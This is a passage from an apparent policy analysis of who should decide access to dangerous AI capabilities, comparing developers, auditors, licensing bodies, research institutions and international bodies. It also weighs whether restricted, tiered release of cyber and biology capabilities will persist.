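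The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle such conflicts. An auditor could assess safeguards it helped design, or agree to leave the worst risks out of the audit. Desai would require auditors to disclose their business ties, publish their methods and submit to quality reviews, as auditors in finance and cybersecurity already do. Desai runs a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are real. Having a public body assign auditors would close the most obvious gap, because companies would no longer choose their own.

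### Licensing by regulators: the MAIAM proposal

Unlike an auditor, who reviews someone else's decisions, a licensing body makes the decisions itself. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, sort AI systems into three tiers and set the conditions of access to each.

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Weights |
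|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2 | Research and development | Identified users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Open or restricted |
| 3 | Frontier work, such as defence or critical infrastructure | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose, whose use is recorded | Not available to download |

The body would score each system on four measures: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest score decides the tier:

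T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage/safety)

For example, a tutoring service built on a frontier model would score 1 for its declared purpose but 3 for capability, so it would belong in tier 3. This stops a developer from escaping controls by calling a powerful system educational.

Toh and Jain compare three groups that could assign tiers. Developers are fast, but nobody verifies their choices. Legislators have authority but are slow, and their thresholds are coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies, coordinated by an international body that would publish criteria the way the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet protocols.

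The rule would probably restrict far too much. Fable 5.2 is at the frontier in programming and can work alone for long periods, so it would fall into tier 3. Its biology and cyber safeguards would not change that, because good safeguards widen access only within a tier. Ordinary customers would lose a model they now use to write contracts and software, although the danger lies in a few capabilities that the developer can block separately. A regulator could avoid this by classifying capabilities instead of whole systems.

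The comparison with internet protocols is also weak. Companies adopt those protocols because their products would not connect without them, but a developer gains no such benefit from restricting its customers. Toh and Jain acknowledge that some developers will publish weights regardless, that regulators would have to coordinate across borders, and that restricting frontier models concentrates power.

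### Research institutions and the pathogen licensing system

A biologist's own institution is a natural choice to judge who should get access, because it knows who works in the laboratory, what equipment they have and whether a project makes sense. US guidelines for research with engineered DNA require an institution's biosafety committee to have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, so people whose jobs don't depend on the institution provide some check.

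But institutions want the grants and discoveries that access might bring, and a weapons program would presumably have a committee that approved its work. It is therefore better for someone else to decide, using the institution's approval as evidence. Small companies may have no review committee, but they could ask a university's committee or an independent one to review their projects.

The US already combines institutional and government checks in its Federal Select Agent Program, which controls several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it. A laboratory must register, name a responsible official, write security and safety plans, and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access. Approvals last up to three years. The Department of Agriculture inspects the CDC's own laboratories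 to limit the conflict of interest.

Several parts of this system would suit access to AI models. The list of pathogens is public, and so are the grounds for excluding a person, such as a serious criminal conviction. The bar based on nationality applies only to nationals of countries the US designates as sponsors of terrorism, and it exempts permanent residents, whereas the June directive covered all foreigners. A laboratory that loses its registration has 30 days to appeal, and an individual refused access has 180 days.

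The comparison fails in other ways. Inspectors can count vials of a listed bacterium, but a model's dangerous ability is spread through answers to many questions, most of them harmless. The pathogen program supervises a few hundred laboratories at most, while Anthropic estimates that access to advanced cybersecurity tools could involve hundreds of thousands of users. A three-year licence would outlast the model it was written for, since Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. A scientist who is refused a pathogen has few legal ways to get it, but someone refused Mythos can download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

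AI models are easier to supervise than laboratories in one respect, because a model's host can record every request, while inspectors visit laboratories only occasionally. These records would help guard against misuse by people with authorised access, a danger that licensing has never removed. The FBI concluded that a scientist with authorised access to anthrax at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

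### An international body

Epidemics and malware can cross borders, so approving the wrong applicant in San Francisco puts people everywhere at risk. An international body could represent those people, judge a Kenyan applicant by the same standard as an American one, and draw on scientists from many countries.

At present, an international body would have little to work with. Governments are unlikely to share their most sensitive intelligence with rivals, and the body would be slow if it needed their agreement. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that Britain was preparing in October to call for international regulation. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with China, which produces most of the strongest open models.

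A narrower and more realistic approach would be for friendly countries to recognise each other's vetting. If Kenya's authorities had already confirmed a company's identity and biosafety arrangements, for example, an American developer would not have to repeat the checks. This would not require a treaty with China or any exchange of secrets.

### The candidates compared

| | Expertise | Secret threat information | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability | Treatment of foreigners |
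|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on the model | Little | Sales, competitors and investors | Days to weeks | Mainly reputation and lawsuits | Can accept them if its government allows |
| National government | Strong in security, uneven elsewhere | Most | Uses the models itself, and has political interests | Fast in an emergency, slow to write rules | Courts and voters, if they can see the reasons | Usually puts its own citizens first |
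| Auditor | Good on controls, varies on science | Little without clearance | Depends on fees | Weeks to months | Professional standards, still undefined for AI | Neutral, but checks only the company's rules |
| Licensing body | Good if it can hire specialists | Some, if government shares it | Low if funding is secure | Probably slow | Courts and legislature | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Research institution | Best on its own staff and projects | Almost none | Wants grants and results | Weeks | Funders and regulators | Can vouch for foreign staff, but not for outsiders |
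| International body | Potentially broad | Only what members share | Rivalry between members | Slowest | Indirect, through governments | Potentially the fairest |

No candidate is good at all three decisions. Developers are well placed to decide when a model is ready, provided a regulator can stop a release on stated grounds. A licensing body with staff scientists would better judge which capabilities need approval, because a company should not set the limits on its own sales. Developers can vet most applicants, using evidence from research institutions. Government checks make sense for the few applicants with the most dangerous projects, where intelligence about their funders or employers matters most.

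### What a fair procedure would need

Applicants need to know the criteria in advance, whoever decides. Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers largely meet this standard, but the secret threshold in the June order does not. Officials can reasonably object that publishing a test helps people evade it, but they could keep only the test questions secret and publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the evidence they accept.

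Refused applicants should be told why. Some of the reasons will involve classified information, a problem governments have handled before. After a federal court found the US procedure for challenging the No Fly List inadequate, the government began telling citizens on the list about their status and, where possible, giving them an unclassified summary of the grounds. Officials could have provided a similar summary in June, naming the kind of attack they feared without explaining how to carry it out.

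Deadlines should apply to restrictions as well as applications. A government facing a sudden danger may have to act before it has finished investigating. Its order could expire after 14 days unless officials presented evidence for renewing it. The suspension of Fable lasted 19 days, so officials would have had to justify renewing it once.

Finally, people denied access should be able to **appeal** to someone who did not make the original decision. Anthropic's cybersecurity program and OpenAI's biology program both let the company end access at its sole discretion. An appeal panel need not be expensive. If a program wrongly refused 1,000 researchers a year, all of them appealed, and each case took three hours, the appeals would take 3,000 hours, less than two full-time reviewers work in a year. Malicious applicants would appeal too, and might use the reasons for their refusal to write a better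 application, so the panel should see the whole file and be free to ask for new evidence. Foreign applicants would benefit most, because they can't vote out the officials who exclude them and few could afford to sue in an American court.

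## Whether restricted release will remain standard

Developers now withhold whole models for much less time than they once did. The table shows how many days after a model's limited release its developer offered it, or a model of similar ability, to ordinary customers.

| Model | First users | Limited debut | Broad release | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | OpenAI and four research groups | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
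| Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing members | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 customers | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Approved cyber defenders | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Users of Moonshot's own service | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026, as open weights | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Approved cyber defenders | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 13 |

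(Anyone could use Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's service from the first day, so its 12 days apply only to the weights. Carbon's count starts with the announcement, shortly before defenders got the model.)

In the two longest cases, someone else released a comparable model sooner. Two master's students published their copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced the original, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The shorter counts leave out any delay before the announcement. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the preview, so the public waited about six weeks from the first briefings. Some of the withholding may have shifted to the period before the announcement, when outsiders can't see it.

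Other restrictions have no end date. OpenAI has limited GPT-Rosalind to approved organisations since April and its cyber models since May. Anthropic has given Mythos 5 only to approved users since June, and Google has limited its specialised cyber models since July. Fable's blocks on professional biology and exploit-writing are also open-ended.

### From whole models to capabilities

The dates suggest that restrictions on particular capabilities are becoming permanent, even as whole models are withheld only briefly. GPT-5.6 had both kinds of restriction. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the organisations in the June preview could use both the ordinary models and versions with relaxed safeguards. The limit on the ordinary models ended after 13 days, but in August OpenAI was still offering GPT-5.6-Cyber only to users it had approved for its most permissive tier.

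Google adopted restricted release later than Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it a useful check on whether the practice will remain standard. On 30 September it released Gemini 4 Argon only through its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the members as high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that safely releasing such capabilities "requires a phased approach", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

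Subscribers to Google's paid plans got Argon 13 days later. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the model is meant to refuse requests for malicious code or for instructions involving dangerous biological materials. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes approved defenders' access as guardrail-free. Google's arrangement is much like Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos.

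Google repeated the sequence with Gemini 4 Carbon, then skipped the first stage with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Paying customers got Neon immediately, and only a security-focused variant was to go to Fairwind members first, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Neon*. But Neon is the middle model of its family, so Google may have seen little reason to restrict it when the stronger Carbon was already on sale.

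A small model can also have a restricted version. In July, Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to frontline defenders, citing the technology's "dual-use nature." Quartz reported that the model found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, compared with 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash. That is only 17 percent more, though the difference may be larger for writing exploits, which the test did not measure.

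The first half of the pattern holds up fairly well, partly because new models replace old ones quickly. Argon was Google's flagship for 28 days before Google announced Carbon, and ordinary customers couldn't use it for 13 of those days. If Google had restricted Argon for 63 days, as long as Mythos Preview was restricted, it would have released Argon to the public weeks after announcing Carbon.

But 13 days is too short for the purpose developers usually give. Kovacs reported that Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, and few hospital systems could install a fix that fast. A company that controls its own code can do a lot in two weeks, but for most other defenders the period is mainly a test of the model and its safeguards before public release.

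It is too early to call these 2026 restrictions permanent, since the oldest is less than eight months old. Anthropic has also loosened some of its restrictions, reopening elementary biology to Fable users in August and searches of source code in September. Still, none of the three companies has dropped its restrictions on cyber or biology altogether, and they seem to be planning for the long term. OpenAI's approvals for GPT-Rosalind, for example, carry over to later models.

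### Biology and cyber limits at Google, xAI and Meta

Google restricts public use of its models in both biology and cybersecurity, but has a clear route to looser limits only in cybersecurity. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists only one program under "Trusted Access", Fairwind, which is for cybersecurity. A hospital's security team can therefore apply for fewer restrictions, but a virologist there has no equivalent program. As a result, Google's biology safeguards allow fewer exceptions than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, even where they block less.

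The evidence on xAI concerns an older model, Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers tests of the model's dual-use abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Grok 4.20 restricts biology requests, but of the BioTIER prompts it should have refused, it refused fewer in July than in May, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more. The system card is evidence that xAI evaluates cyber risk, but a capability test does not establish how much hacking help the public can get.

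In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to withhold any model that reached "high" risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons until safeguards had reduced the risk. In September 2026 it signed the White House accord, whose internal controls cover the same dangers. Neither commitment specifies how a Meta model will respond to an ordinary user who asks about a virus or an exploit, or whether an approved user will get more help.

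There is therefore good evidence of a standing two-tier system at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For xAI and Meta, there is evidence of safeguards or promises of them, but no good evidence of such a system.

### Why restriction continues

**Rising capability** is the best-supported reason to expect restricted release to remain standard. Between June and September, OpenAI's newest models crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon easily beat the previous record on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding weak points in complex software (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*). Each improvement gives a developer a new reason for caution, even if the restrictions on its previous model turned out to be unnecessary.

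Government pressure matters even when officials issue no order. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 26 June the two companies announced, within hours of each other, that their newest models would go to small groups of trusted partners. Three months later Google volunteered to give the US government early access to Argon, one day after its chief executive attended the signing of the White House accord. Google may well have done this without the June precedent. But after Anthropic had to withdraw Fable for 19 days, a two-week preview must have seemed a small concession if it reduced the risk of having to withdraw a model that customers already relied on.

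The effect of liability is harder to document. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but that is a penalty for breaking the AI Act's rules and doesn't compensate victims. A developer's liability for a cyberattack or an epidemic that a customer caused is much less certain. However, if a company called an ability dangerous and then sold it to everyone without safeguards, victims' lawyers could use its warning as strong evidence against it.

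Developers benefit from selling privileged access mostly in indirect ways. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at launch, so approved users paid no premium for looser safeguards. Google gives some Fairwind members exclusive access to its cyber models, which they can use in CodeMender, its tool for finding and repairing flaws. A bank that builds its security work around such a tool will probably stay a customer for years. Exclusivity also brings publicity, as the scramble for Mythos Preview showed.

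Computing power was scarce in June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June and warned that users might then need to buy credits "until capacity expands", according to the Free Press Journal. A company that can't serve everyone loses less by restricting access. But prices and usage caps are simpler ways to handle a shortage than vetting users. When Google opened Carbon to consumers in November, it limited the model to its AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the US, and set daily limits on its use in Search (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Those limits control demand but would not keep out criminals who can pay for the plan.

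### What wears it down

Delaying a release loses sales, and AI developers compete hard for a new model's first customers. Google, for example, sold Carbon to developers at half price until 1 December. None of the companies has published how much a restriction cost it, but hypothetical figures can show why restricting capabilities is easier to sustain.

If a model would earn $50 million a week, a 13-day delay costs about $93 million, assuming none of the sales are merely postponed. If the company instead releases the model on time with cyber and biology safeguards that drive away 2 percent of sales, it loses $1 million a week. Those losses would take 93 weeks to match the cost of the delay, whereas Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with version 5.1 after 12 weeks. Even if the safeguards drove away 10 percent of sales, it would take about 19 weeks. A company that wants to reduce the danger therefore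 has a strong incentive to restrict dangerous capabilities and release the rest of the model quickly.

Customer complaints have led companies to adjust their limits more than to remove them. After the outcry over its hidden limits on AI research, Anthropic made the limits visible but kept them. Many of the complaints came from qualified professionals, and a company can satisfy them by approving them individually. Complaints can therefore strengthen restricted release by creating demand for access programs. More precise classifiers have a similarly mixed effect. They spare many harmless users the need for approval, but they also make it easier to sell a dangerous model with its most dangerous capabilities blocked.

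Competitors are a more serious threat to restricted release. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in C and C++ code, SiliconANGLE reported 86.2 percent for Google's restricted Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, 83.8 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With three companies this close, none can keep the ability scarce by restricting its own model, and the safeguards of the most permissive company matter most. The scores don't reflect every safeguard a customer would meet, so they are stronger evidence that the models are similarly capable than that the public can use them with similar freedom.

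Open-weight models set a firmer limit on how long restricting a model is useful. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in the UK institute's simulated attacks about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Restricting a model of that strength now inconveniences honest customers but does little to stop a criminal who can rent enough servers to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Restricting a newer model can still make sense, but only while it stays ahead of open-weight models.

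### Forecasts and stated positions

OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, was "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI" and that the problems would grow over time. When it published the full GPT-2 that November, OpenAI said it had kept to its plan, even though larger models were already public, to give the field a test case.

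OpenAI's 2019 forecast looked wrong for several years, but by late 2026 it looked much better. But OpenAI had expected developers to release models in steps and study the effects of each step. A 13-day preview leaves little time for that, and the lasting restrictions depend on vetting and classifiers, which played little part in 2019.

OpenAI currently says it believes in broad access and does not want government approval of customers to become the default. This position is compatible with keeping its own access programs, which it has since expanded. In June, Anthropic began selling to the general public, with safeguards, a class of model it had at first considered too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Google has said it releases its models in phases because of how capable they are, which implies more phases as they become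 more capable.

US officials have said that companies alone decide when to release a model, but also that the government has tools to limit companies that don't cooperate. Alex Stamos thinks holding back American models only helps China, while Dean Ball expects trouble from an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Stamos's objection is strongest against withholding whole models, because the public then loses the harmless uses too. Ball's objection applies more to the future, and a published law would address part of it.

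### How the practice could end, persist or become licensing

| Outcome | What would bring it about | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Open models match restricted ones within weeks, or defenders fix flaws as fast as models find them | A leading developer sells its least restricted cyber model to anyone |
| Persists | Open models stay months behind, and safeguards prevent obvious disasters | New flagships reach the public within weeks, while access programs keep growing |
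| Hardens into licensing | A serious attack that investigators trace to a public model, or another emergency suspension | A law lets officials refuse a release or reject a user |

Restricted release seems most likely to persist through 2027, mainly because developers lose little by restricting capabilities. I expect short previews of whole models to be less durable, because a developer that has fallen behind its rivals will be tempted to skip the preview, and if nothing goes wrong, others will probably do the same.

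Restricted release could end in cybersecurity but continue in biology. Programmers can repair software, and attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has patched. If the new tools eventually let programmers remove most serious flaws before shipping their code, there will be less reason to restrict models' ability to write exploits. That is still a long way off, and an early sign of progress would be a shrinking backlog of unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. Defending people against a new pathogen is harder, because vaccines take months at best and a virus can spread around the world in weeks. Even if a dangerous biological ability became available in open models, AI developers might keep blocking it in their own to avoid blame.

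Licensing would probably come after an emergency. Congress could act within months of a disaster, and the Commerce Department has already shown that it can act within a day. Licensing could also develop less visibly through the White House accord. If the signatories' internal standards start to specify which users a company may accept, and officials then make those standards a condition of government contracts or export licences, companies will in effect need a licence even without a licensing law. A US licensing requirement would not bind Moonshot, though China's draft export controls could give Beijing similar power over Chinese models.
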